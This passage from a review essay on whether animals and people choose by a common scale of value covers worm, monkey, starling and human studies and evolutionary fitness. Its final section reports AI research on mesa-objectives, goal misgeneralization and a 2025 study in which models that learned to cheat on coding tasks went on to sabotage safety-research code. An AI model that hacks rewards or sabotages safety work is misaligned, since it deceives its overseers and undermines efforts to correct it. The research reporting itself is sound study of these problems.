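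Katzen and colleagues' results count against several things the worms might have been maximising. A worm that maximised its total food, or its intake of the better food, would have fed from only one stream, but the worms generally ate some of both. The results don't fit a simple model of growth either. Worms grow at 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the poorer one, a difference too small to explain why they ever favoured the more dilute stream. The worms' behaviour fits a subjective currency, but nobody has yet matched it to an evolutionary one.

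### Steering by smell

The worms pumped at about the same rate in both streams, so their preferences showed in where they kept their heads. A worm moves by bending from side to side, and it bends further towards the side where an attractive smell or taste is getting stronger. In the clamp, the same habit keeps its head in the preferred stream for longer.

Katzen and colleagues prove that such a worm satisfies GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its pumps on a food when that food becomes cheaper relative to the other. The shopper buying oranges and apples could contradict herself only by spending a larger share of her money on oranges when they were expensive than when they were cheap, which this rule forbids. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of budgets, and with two goods, ruling out contradictions between pairs also rules out longer cycles. Even a worm that ignored prices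 and always split its pumps equally would pass. Following the rule isn't necessary, since at least one person in an earlier experiment satisfied GARP without doing so.

The researchers also suggest how neurons could implement the rule. Some of the worm's smell and taste neurons become active when a stimulus gets weaker, and others when it gets stronger. Earlier experiments showed that activating two types of the first kind cuts a head bend short. The suggestion assumes that the rest of the first kind do the same, that the second kind extend the bend, and that the total effect of each kind changes steadily with the relative density of the foods. The worm would then spend more time in a stream as the food in it got relatively denser.

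Katzen and colleagues looked for a record of value in one pair of these neurons, called AWC. AWC became active when the experimenters switched the worm from the better food to the poorer one, and training strengthened this response. Mutants with defects in AWC and one other type of neuron still preferred the better food, but training had no detectable effect on them. However, across the seven budgets, AWC's activity didn't correlate with the utility of what the worms ate, the strength of their preference, or any other measure of value the researchers tried. It was highest when the two foods were about equally dense, so that density gave no clue to which was better. The researchers concluded that AWC signals changes in relative quality rather than value.

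Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward in many animals, also affects the worm's preferences. Mutants with much less dopamine had weaker preferences, and training didn't strengthen those preferences. The mutants spent as much time on the food as other worms did, so they hadn't had less experience of it. The worms seem to need dopamine either to learn which food is better or to act on what they have learned.

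Whether this mechanism represents value depends on how strictly we define "represents". If the model is right, the neurons' combined activity reflects both the quality and the density of the food, and the worm uses that activity to steer. That is enough for a proximal currency in the loose sense, much like the sea slug's appetitive state. The strict sense requires a single state that registers how good each food is overall, and nobody has found one. But AWC is only one of 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to food, so it is too early to say that the worm lacks such a state.

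Some of this consistency also seems to come from the worm's anatomy. A restrained worm keeps waving its head, so it may be unable to feed from only one stream. In the fitted utility function, the resulting mixed diet appears as a preference for having some of each food. Worms' choices between pairs of odours are mostly transitive, but with many exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices to processes inside single sensory neurons.

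### Juice, neurons and exchange rates

A monkey's brain is far harder to map, but researchers can record from individual neurons while the animal makes hundreds of choices. They have concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices, and the experimenters find the ratio at which it is indifferent. If it chooses three drops of apple juice about as often as one drop of grape, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

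Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, reported neurons whose activity tracked the value of the juices on offer and of the one the monkey chose. This activity did not depend on which juice was on the left or which way the monkey had to move. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of these cells. "Offer value" cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells to the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and "chosen juice" cells to which juice that is. If a monkey values three drops of apple juice as much as one drop of grape, a chosen value cell should respond equally to both. The three groups represent both the inputs and the outcome of a decision, so they could be parts of a circuit that makes the choice.

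Later work by the same researchers connected these cells to transitivity. Some of the cells respond to an option in the same way whatever the alternative is. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to steak on a restaurant menu being worth the same whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. If each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the animal always takes the option with the higher value, its choices can't go in a circle.

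A single exchange rate between two juices is fairly simple to track. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) gave monkeys choices between bundles of two liquids. One monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape. By finding many such pairs, the researchers could draw indifference curves, which connect all the bundles that an animal likes equally well.

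They then recorded from 694 neurons. To count as following the monkey's preferences, a neuron had to respond about equally to all the bundles on one curve and change its response steadily from one curve to the next. Some neurons did this even when the preferred bundle contained less of one of the liquids, so their responses can't have depended on the amount of that liquid alone. Others responded to only one liquid, but their combined responses followed the curves. The result is close to the strict test for an inner scale, in which very different options put the animal in the same state because they are equally good. It is slightly weaker because the researchers checked only that they could detect no difference along each curve, and they could have missed a small one.

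People's choices can be just as orderly. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues had 24 people choose between pairs of milkshakes, each pair made up of one fatty and one sugary shake, and found indifference curves about as accurate as those of trained monkeys. The curves also correlated with what the participants bid for the milkshakes in an auction-like task that rewards honest bids. But the study measured behaviour, and researchers usually rely on brain scans to find out how people make such choices.

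### What brain scans can show

In 2012 the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed 13 studies that used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In some studies the only reward was money, sometimes with delays or risks attached. Ten included other rewards, such as food, drink, a good reputation, attractive faces or the avoidance of pain. Levy and Glimcher marked where activity related to value was strongest in each study. The points clustered in a small area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes and overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex. Spurrett discusses their review in a blog post, *The root of all value (2014)*.

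Finding that the same brain area responds to different rewards doesn't show that it values them on a common scale. Suppose someone likes $10 as much as a particular meal, and activity in one area rises with both the amount of money and the quality of the food. If the activity is 5 for the $10 and 3 for the meal, it correlates with value for each kind of reward, but someone who chose by this activity would always take the money, despite liking both equally. Levy and Glimcher therefore require the activity to be equal whenever two different rewards are equally desirable. By their count, only two of the studies provided such evidence, one comparing money with time spent looking at attractive faces and the other comparing money with food.

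Spurrett points out that all the studies included money, so they can't show how the brain compares two rewards when neither is money. He also wants tests of rewards that people say they will never trade off, or can't compare. Each point in a brain scan also covers a great many neurons, so separate groups of neurons for food and money could lie side by side and look like one common signal.

*The valuation system (2013)*, a larger analysis of 206 studies, found two general patterns of brain activity related to value. In one set of regions, studies had reported both positive and negative effects of value. Those regions may respond to how striking an option is, since very good and very bad options both attract attention. Walasek and Brown doubt that people have a single scale, but say it is well established that activity in some regions reflects the size of rewards.

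Even activity that matched perfectly across rewards might have no effect on an animal's choices. To establish a proximal currency, researchers need to show that changing the activity changes the choices.

### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that researchers have assumed the brain computes values and then looked for them. They define value as an item's worth on a single scale that applies to every kind of good. They accept that the brain may sometimes compute it, but deny that animals normally choose this way. Someone offered an orange or a car can pick the one she needs without working out what either is worth. When people can decide which information to look at, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving on to the next feature, instead of adding up everything about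 one option first.

Hayden and Niv cite a 2011 paper by the psychologist Ivo Vlaev and colleagues among their sources for models that explain choice by comparison, without valuation. In one such model, "decision by sampling", a shopper judges a price by how it ranks among other prices she can remember. A $4 coffee seems a bargain if she remembers five coffees she bought in an expensive city, four of which cost more, but it seems expensive if she remembers five she bought at home, all of which cost less. Her brain needs to track only which price is lower, not by how much, and her opinion of the coffee will change with the prices she remembers.

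Hayden and Niv also offer explanations other than value for the neural activity that researchers have recorded. When an option is better, an animal attends to it more, is more aroused, moves more vigorously and is more likely to be planning the action that obtains it. A neuron involved in any of these processes will respond more to better options. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value.

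Another possibility is that the neurons signal which option is on offer, but not its value. Suppose an experiment uses three juices and a neuron has a different, arbitrary response to each. Ranking the juices by the strength of its responses can give six different orders. One matches the order of the juices' values and another reverses it, so a third of such neurons will appear to track value. This fits the fact that some orbitofrontal neurons respond more to better options, others respond less, and most show no relation to value.

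Some results count against this explanation. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that orbitofrontal neurons respond less to an odour associated with a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice and no longer wants it, even though the juice itself has not changed. The findings of Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also fit the explanation poorly, because neurons with arbitrary responses to each bundle would be unlikely to respond equally to all the bundles on one curve and differently to those on the next.

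Hayden and Niv's stronger objection is that many of the signals depend on what else is available. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such a response looks more like the outcome of a comparison than an input to one. In later studies, monkeys saw one option after the other, and activity during the second offer reflected the difference in value between the two. But the evidence is mixed. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues recorded a neuron that responded similarly to the bundle the monkey chose whether or not the alternative contained any juice.

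It is also unclear what would count as evidence of a value signal in the brain. Experimenters can make people prefer an item by directing more attention to it, which shouldn't change what it is worth. Activity in brain areas associated with value changes along with the preference. Hayden and Niv think a true value signal should stay the same in such cases, but they see no independent way to measure value and check. They propose a test based on addition. If two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice, seeing them together for the first time should produce the same response as seeing one picture that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had done this experiment.

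Part of this objection depends on how Hayden and Niv define value. They require a record of an item's worth that can differ from what the animal chooses. In a subjective currency, however, an option's value is whatever the agent's choices reveal, so if extra attention makes someone choose an item more often, its value has risen. A neural signal that rose with that value would be behaving as a proximal currency should.

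### Learning without storing values

Hayden and Niv's alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from rewards, and relies on "reward prediction errors". A prediction error is the difference between how well things went and how well the agent expected them to go:

δ = r + V′ − V.

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is the total future reward it expected beforehand, and V′ is the future reward it expects from now on. If a monkey expected two drops of juice, gets three and expects nothing further, the error is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons in mammals signal this kind of error.

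In an actor-critic system, the critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and the actor learns how strongly to favour each action. The actor makes the last action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse. Neither part stores the value of each action.

Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Once the animal usually earns three drops, the critic predicts about three. Earning one or two drops then produces a negative error, so the actor stops choosing the first two actions. It may also settle on one of the two best actions by chance, so its final weights could be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal can choose perfectly with these weights, but they don't show that two drops are better than one or that the last two actions are equally good.

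Some human choices look as though people learn this way. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options rewarded them more often, and separately which of two other options punished them less often. When they were then offered the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, even though the other could bring rewards but no punishment. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each pair and avoid the other, without storing what either was worth. But people who stored each option's value relative to its original alternative would make the same mistake. The result is therefore better evidence against values stored on the same scale across situations than against stored values of every kind.

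The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada replies in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) that this kind of learning needs a common currency too. The learning signal is a single quantity that can combine rewards as different as food and safety, and it determines how far each action's weight goes up or down. So even if the animal doesn't consult values when it chooses, it used them earlier to learn what to choose.

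This is a good defence of the claim that the brain has a scale of value somewhere, but it gives up Shizgal and Conover's idea that an animal needs such a scale at the moment of choice. On Sripada's account, a monkey that has finished learning could choose without consulting one. By Spurrett's definition, the learning signal is a proximal currency only if the processes that use it count as part of action selection. They plainly do while the monkey is learning, but this is less clear afterwards, when the signal no longer changes anything. Sripada also argues that the learned weights convey information about value because they pick out the actions that maximise it. A lookup table that lists only the best action conveys the same information, so this argument works only if we read "represents" loosely.

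### Interfering with the brain

Recordings can't show whether neural activity affects choice, so some researchers have altered the activity directly. When monkeys chose between two juices, electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex at 25 microamps or more biased their choices. The researchers attributed this to the current changing the values of the offers.

In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) used weaker currents of 5 to 15 microamps. They presented the two offers one after the other, so a monkey could compare them only once it had seen the second. If the current altered the values, the exchange rate between the juices should shift. If it interfered with the comparison, that rate should stay the same but the choices should become more erratic.

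Stimulation made choices more erratic during the second offer but not during the first, and it didn't change the exchange rate in either case. The monkeys probably hadn't lost interest, because they didn't make more errors in carrying out the task or respond more slowly. They also didn't fall back on habits such as always choosing one side. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that neurons in this region help compare values.

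This is much better evidence that the activity affects choice than a correlation would be. It also makes action plans a less likely explanation, since the region doesn't seem to represent movements or locations, and such weak currents are unlikely to spread to areas that do. But stimulation doesn't reveal what the affected neurons represent. If they encoded which juice the monkey preferred but not how much either was worth, disturbing them could still make the monkey's choices erratic.

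Damage to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex also affects choice. *Economic and social values in the brain* lists indecisiveness and poor economic decisions among the symptoms linked to problems in this area. Katzen and colleagues mention a study that used the efficiency index to measure how far patients with such damage fall short of consistency. In these patients, at least, consistent choice seems to depend on a region where researchers have found signals of value.

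Studies of rodents conflict on whether economic choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. When experimenters temporarily shut down this region in mice, the animals stopped making sensible trade-offs and fell back on habits such as licking on the same side or choosing the same juice as last time. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no such effect in rats. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes this conflict and adds that several other brain regions also represent subjective value and influence choices. An animal could therefore have a scale of value that doesn't depend on any one region.

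Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, say that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced. They suggest an emerging alternative view, in which the region represents the structure of a task, such as what leads to what, and animals use this to predict outcomes, including their value. That would explain why its neurons often reflect value, and why animals can sometimes choose without them.

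### How much of the common currency is left

Sripada's March 2026 paper defends a more modest theory than the one Hayden and Niv attacked. He treats the common currency as an empirical hypothesis that applies to many kinds of decision but may be false of some. He accepts that someone who uses a heuristic, such as going by the most important feature, doesn't choose directly on the basis of value. But he argues that people learn which heuristics work well in which situations by weighing a method's likely benefit against the time and effort it takes. If so, a shopper might use value to pick a heuristic, and then use that heuristic to choose a camera.

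Sripada applies the same idea to conflicts within the brain. One system might estimate that an action is worth 12 and an alternative worth 4, while another system, which has learned only what to do, recommends the alternative. The brain can't directly compare these estimates with a recommendation that has no value attached. But it could estimate how well things tend to go when it relies on each system, and follow the better one. He cites experiments in which people relied on slower, more careful planning when there was more to gain from it, but not when planning would have been no more accurate than habit. A rule to plan whenever the stakes are high doesn't predict that exception.

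He also denies that inconsistent choices are evidence against an inner scale of value. Suppose an employer likes two job candidates about equally, one for her personality and the other for her work ethic. A third candidate who closely resembles the first then applies, and the first candidate's chances fall by about half while the second's hardly change. No fixed utility function can explain this, but it can happen if the employer's attention moves between personality and work ethic and she adds up how well each candidate does on whichever she is considering. The totals for the two similar candidates rise at the same moments, so they split the choices that the first would otherwise have won, while the other candidate's total rises at different moments. The employer uses a scale of value throughout, and the inconsistency comes from how she gathers information for it.

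This answer defends the idea of an inner scale, but it also makes the scale harder to detect from behaviour. If the common currency view predicts inconsistent choices as readily as consistent ones, researchers have to support it with evidence about the process of choosing. Sripada accepts that this evidence is contested. Some theorists explain attention and habit without reinforcement learning, and others propose to replace reinforcement learning altogether with the theory that brains work by minimising prediction errors. He says that the common currency view would be false if most of the specific mechanisms he relies on did not exist.

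The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, and Sripada accepts that people often choose without computing them. They still disagree about which is more common, and about whether a scale should count if an animal uses it only in learning or only to select a method.

### Wanting and liking

The scale may not measure how much an animal enjoys things. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", a reward's pull on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Animals normally want what they like, but Berridge and other researchers have found ways to separate the two.

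Researchers measured liking from the animals' faces. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar as other rats do. Losing dopamine seemed to remove their wanting but not their liking. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat much more than usual, but they didn't show more signs of enjoying the taste.

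Facial expressions are only indirect evidence of pleasure, and a rat can't report what it feels. But the same separation between wanting and enjoying would help to explain addiction, in which people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

The distinction between wanting and pleasure affects how we should read the earlier experiments. Shizgal and Conover's rats gave up sugar for pulses of current to the medial forebrain bundle, which passes through the hypothalamus. If the current mainly produced wanting, the exchange rate between pulses and sugar would measure how strongly each attracted the rats, not how much pleasure either gave them. Hayden and Niv acknowledge in a footnote that inferring value from preferences covers only wanting. Sripada likewise defines value by its effect on decisions and sets aside its connection with pleasure.

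*Economic and social values in the brain* distinguishes three things that researchers have measured and called "value": how good a reward is when it arrives, how good the animal expects it to be, and how much it counts when the animal chooses. A utility function that fits an animal's choices describes the third. An addict who keeps choosing a drug he no longer enjoys could satisfy GARP, and the fitted function would rank the drug highest.

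## If an agent was shaped to maximise something, is that what it values?

The addict's choices rank the drug highest, although it doesn't help him or his children survive. His ancestors survived and reproduced, so we might have expected the brain he inherited from them to rank options by how much they help with survival and reproduction. Similarly, we might expect any agent to value a result that natural selection or a training process favoured for long enough. If this inference were sound, we could learn what an agent values from its history, without looking inside it.

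### Why the warbler left in August

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. Some of his answers were about the bird that night. The days had become short enough to make it ready to migrate, and a cold air mass had arrived from the north. Others were about its ancestors. Warblers eat insects, so any that stayed for the winter would have starved, and the survivors passed on a disposition to leave. Mayr called causes in the living bird "proximate" and causes in its evolutionary past "ultimate". (Spurrett's "ultimate" is broader and covers any scale that behaviour fits.)

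The terms are older than Mayr's paper. *Integrating proximate and ultimate causation* (Thierry, 2005) reports that biologists usually credit them to J. R. Baker, who used them in passing in 1938 without defining them. Julian Huxley had already contrasted "immediate" with "ultimate" causes in 1916. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the subject into four questions. For the warbler, these are what triggers its departure, how its readiness to migrate develops as it grows up, how leaving helps it survive and reproduce, and how migration evolved. Biologists usually count the first two as proximate and the last two as ultimate.

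Mayr's warbler shows a problem with inferring an agent's values from the history that shaped it. Its species migrates because birds that stayed behind starved, but the warbler needn't be trying to avoid starvation. Short days and a cold wind are enough to make it leave, even if it has never seen a winter.

Thierry would like biologists to drop the distinction, partly because it encourages them to look for an ultimate cause of every trait. For example, some female mammals show signs of being in heat while pregnant. Biologists have explained this as a way to conceal ovulation, attract males, or mislead males about who the father is, but it may just be an accidental effect of the hormones that regulate pregnancy. Huneman and Martens (2017) add in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that even strong selection can't always produce the fittest design. In some cases, the fittest individuals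 carry two different versions of a gene. Their offspring don't all inherit both versions, so the population always includes some less fit individuals. An agent can therefore be a product of selection without being built to maximise fitness.

### Offspring as a common scale

McNamara and Houston argued in 1986 that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs a common currency for the costs and benefits of different actions. Spurrett uses their claim as his main example of an evolutionary currency.

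For example, suppose a small bird on a winter afternoon can either feed in the open, where a hawk has a 5% chance of catching it, or stay hidden. If the bird is thin, feeding raises its chance of lasting the night from 80% to 95%. Allowing for the hawk, its chance of being alive in the morning is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so it does better to feed. If the bird is fat, feeding raises its chance of lasting the night only from 97% to 99%. With the hawk, that comes to about 94%, so it does better to hide. Food and hawks both affect the bird's chance of living to breed in spring, so that chance is a common currency for comparing them. The value of a meal in this currency depends on how fat the bird is.

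Spurrett quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who thought fitness was a natural scale of this kind and found the economists' notion of utility artificial by comparison. Many economists disagree. Huneman and Martens point out that economists derive an agent's utilities from its preferences, whereas behavioural ecologists start with the effects of each option on fitness and derive the preferences the animal ought to have.

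Those effects are hard to measure. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, explains that a biologist who wanted to find the fitness value of one kind of flower to a hummingbird would have to compare the lifetime reproductive success of birds that fed on it with that of birds that fed on another kind. The hummingbird can't choose flowers by their effect on its fitness either, because its fitness doesn't change detectably when it picks one. It has to choose by something it can detect within a single bout of feeding, and selection will favour birds that use a quantity closely related to fitness. The best quantity varies with the decision. It might be the net rate of energy intake for a hummingbird, the chance of surviving the night for a small bird in winter, or the ratio of energy gained to energy spent for a worker bee.

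Even a biologist with perfect records would have to be careful about what to count. Huneman and Martens discuss an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, adapted here to offspring. One type of animal always leaves 5 offspring, while another leaves 9 or 1 with equal probability, so both average 5. If each animal's outcome is independent of the others', large populations of the two types grow equally fast. But suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and every animal of the gambling type leaves 9 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year. Over one wet and one dry year, the cautious type multiplies by 5 × 5 = 25 and the gambling type by 9 × 1 = 9. Each gambler has the same odds as before, but its type's share of the population will now shrink towards zero.

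When all the risk is shared like this, biologists can still treat the animals as maximising expected utility if they define utility as the logarithm of the number of offspring. This fails when some of the risk is shared and some is individual. One proposed fix is to measure an animal's success relative to the population average. Okasha objects that the animal would then have to adjust its behaviour to how common each type was in the whole population, which it very probably could not do.

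### What the animal works for

Selection gives animals motives that usually serve fitness, but in an unusual environment those motives can stop serving it. The simplest example is that laboratory animals will work for calorie-free sweeteners. When nearly everything sweet contains sugar, a taste for sweetness leads an animal to the same food as a taste for energy would. An experimenter can find out which of the two the animal wants by removing the energy and keeping the sweetness. Spurrett gives sex with contraceptives as a human example.

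Clutch size shows the opposite, that behaviour can serve fitness without a matching motive. Suppose each chick in a brood of n survives with probability 1 − n/10, because the chicks share the food, and each egg laid now means 0.25 fewer surviving chicks for the parents in later years. Four eggs produce 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 survivors and lose 1 later, a net gain of 1.4. The net gain is 1.35 for three eggs and 1.25 for five. Birds that lay four eggs will leave the most descendants, but they don't have to find four eggs more satisfying than five. As Spurrett puts it, the players in this game are genotypes and the payoffs are successful offspring, so rewarding an individual bird would probably make no difference.

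The biologist McFarland distinguished the costs an environment imposes on an animal from the function that the animal's behaviour minimises. Suppose a small bird that spends half the day hiding from hawks moves to an island without them but goes on hiding for just as long. Feeding in the open is no longer dangerous, yet the bird's behaviour still fits a function that penalises it heavily. A biologist could estimate the environment's costs by counting hawks and starved birds, and the bird's own function by watching what it gives up to stay hidden. The two would match in a perfectly adapted animal, though neither has to be represented in its brain.

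### Three senses of "rational"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "rational". Huneman and Martens report that Kacelnik separated three meanings of it in 2006. Philosophers and psychologists usually call an agent rational if it reasons well, for instance by revising its beliefs correctly in light of new evidence. Economists call it rational if its choices are consistent, and biologists if its behaviour maximises fitness or a good proxy for fitness. Kacelnik thinks we know too little about how animals reason to call them rational in the philosophers' sense. We can apply the other two senses just by observing what an animal does and what happens as a result.

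An animal can be rational in one of these senses and not in another. An animal that always chose the least nourishing food available would be consistent but would soon starve. Conversely, *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) mentions animals that sensibly try options that yield less energy in the short term. An observer who expected them always to take the highest-energy option would see a mistake, but they may be learning something they can use later.

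Economists can test whether choices are consistent, but Bateson says that behavioural ecologists take it for granted that behaviour ultimately maximises fitness, and test only which proxy the animal uses. This has been a productive way to study foraging, but its successes don't independently confirm the assumption. Huneman and Martens warn that a biologist can always describe an apparent mistake as a side effect of a rule that works well in more common situations. That explanation is empty without measurements of how common those situations are and how well the rule works in them.

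### A forager whose best choices go in a circle

An animal can violate the economists' standard because it meets the biologists' one. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that a forager that maximises its rate of food gain can have intransitive preferences. Huneman and Martens give a simplified version of the model with three kinds of prey, which differ in how much energy they contain and how long they take to eat.

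| Prey | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

While the forager is eating one item, it can't take another. A and C disappear after one unit of time, whether or not the forager takes them. B stays if it was there at the start, and no new items arrive. The forager tries to get as much energy as possible in 20 units of time.

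| Available | Best plan | Energy | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B four times | 32 | A (20) |
| B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times (32) |
| A and C | A | 20 | C, then nothing (18) |
| A, B and C | C, then B twice | 34 | B four times (32) |

The forager takes B over A, C over B, and A over C, so its choices go in a circle. Adding B to the choice between A and C also makes it switch from A to C, even though it doesn't take B first. The circle arises because C leaves half the time free. If B is available, C is the start of a very good plan, but otherwise the forager spends ten units waiting after it takes C.

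The model needs two premises, according to the University of Bristol's press release, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. The options available now must indicate which will be available soon, and at least one option must take a different amount of time from the others. The second premise matters because if every prey took equally long to eat, the forager's choice wouldn't affect when it was free again, so it could take the most energy each time and its choices would be transitive. The press release says that earlier work relied on changes in the animal's state, such as its hunger, which this model doesn't need. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) had reached a similar result with options that the animal doesn't take but that insure it against a run of bad luck.

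If this forager had any fixed ranking of A, B and C, it would get less energy on at least one menu. If it always preferred C to B and B to A, for example, it would take C over A and get 18 units instead of 20. A trader also couldn't exploit the forager by offering a series of swaps, as economists fear for agents with circular preferences, because a trader who carried all three kinds of prey would be offering it all three. The forager would take C and keep it.

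Huneman and Martens deny that the forager is irrational even in the economists' sense. They borrow a distinction between objects of choice, here the three prey, and objects of preference, what the animal ends up with. "C, then nothing" and "C, then B twice" are different outcomes, and once we separate them the forager has a single ranking, from best to worst: C then B twice, B four times, A, and C then nothing. Redescribing options can make any behaviour look consistent, but here total energy over 20 units of time fixes the ranking before anyone sees a choice and lets us predict what the forager will do with new kinds of prey.

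The inconsistency is still real. An observer who recorded only which prey the forager took would be right that no utility function over A, B and C fits its choices, but wrong to conclude that nothing was being maximised or that the animal was badly adapted. The forager's rule could also work badly in her laboratory. Suppose she offered B and C, and took B away only if the forager chose C. The forager would choose C and get 18 units, when it could have had 32 by continuing to choose B.

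### Hummingbirds and starlings

The model shows that a well-adapted animal could make circular choices, but not that real animals do so for this reason. Some real animals do make choices that look inconsistent. Bateson and colleagues let wild hummingbirds choose between a flower with 20 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and one with 40 microlitres of 20% solution, which contain about the same amount of sugar. When they added a third flower with 10 microlitres of 30% solution, which was both smaller in volume and less concentrated than the 40% flower, the birds chose the 40% flower more often.

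Bateson suggests that the birds rank flowers separately by volume and by concentration. When there are two flowers, each ranks first on one feature and second on the other, so they tie. The added flower is weaker than the concentrated one but stronger than the large one, so the large flower drops to third on concentration while the concentrated flower stays second on volume. This rule can lead a bird to take the poorer option, but it is quick and needs little computation, so selection might still favour it.

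European starlings have chosen more consistently. In *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker*, Schuck-Paim (2003) tested them on several kinds of foraging choice, including choices between foods with more or less predictable delays before eating. Their preferences were stable and transitive, and adding an option didn't make them choose an existing one more often. Starlings were also consistent in a later experiment with up to six options that differed in delay or in the chance of getting food.

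Hunger may explain some of the disagreement. Experimenters can't describe the options to a bird, so they train it on them. A bird trained with a poor third option may eat less and be hungrier when tested. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports starling experiments in which an inferior option affected choices only when the birds' energy reserves differed between conditions. A hungry bird and a full one can reasonably want different things, as the thin and fat birds did on the winter afternoon.

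Still, starlings value food by more than how soon it comes. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* describes birds choosing between options they had learned about in different settings. When two options had the same delay but one had ranked higher in its original setting, the birds chose the higher-ranked one about 70% of the time. Delay also mattered. When both options had ranked equally in their original settings, the birds chose the one with half the delay about 80% of the time.

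In the experiments in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings preferred an option that signalled in advance whether food was coming, although it delivered food less often and they could not act on the information. Such a preference could help an animal get more food in the wild. Suppose a predator takes 1 minute to find prey and 10 minutes to chase it. It catches half of one kind, without knowing in advance which chases will succeed, so each meal takes 2 × 11 = 22 minutes. It catches only a fifth of another kind, but can tell at once which chases are hopeless and abandon them, so each meal takes five searches and one chase, or 15 minutes. If an experimenter forces the predator to finish every chase, each meal of the second kind takes 55 minutes. A predator that had evolved to prefer early information would still choose the second kind.

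Schuck-Paim concludes that models of optimal behaviour show how good different outcomes are for an animal, but not how it processes information. Selection produces motives that usually lead to good outcomes in the species' normal conditions. A starling can therefore choose consistently without valuing what selection favoured. It is also possible for a forager to appear inconsistent while maximising exactly what selection favoured.

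### Reward in training and the goal a system learns

AI researchers have noticed a similar gap between the objective used to train a system and what the system then pursues. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the "base objective". If the trained system itself searches for actions that score well on some objective, they call that objective its "mesa-objective". Training adjusts the system according to its results, so if two mesa-objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the results don't favour the one that matches the base objective.

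Lauro Langosco and colleagues give a small example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents to play a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Like the sweetener experiment, this test separates two things that had always gone together. It doesn't show that the agents represented the end of the level as a goal, because they may just have learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles, much as the cleaning robot backs away from stairs without valuing safety.

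Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that this doesn't by itself make the agent seek reward. For example, the actor in Hayden and Niv's actor-critic system can choose well after training without representing reward. Turner's argument is about what to expect by default, so there can be exceptions. An agent that plans by predicting its future reward does seek reward, and a system that understands how its developers score it might learn to aim at the score.

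More recent experiments with language models show that what a system learns can depend on more than which behaviour earns the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also started behaving badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, models rewarded for the same behaviour still learned to cheat, but mostly didn't behave badly elsewhere.

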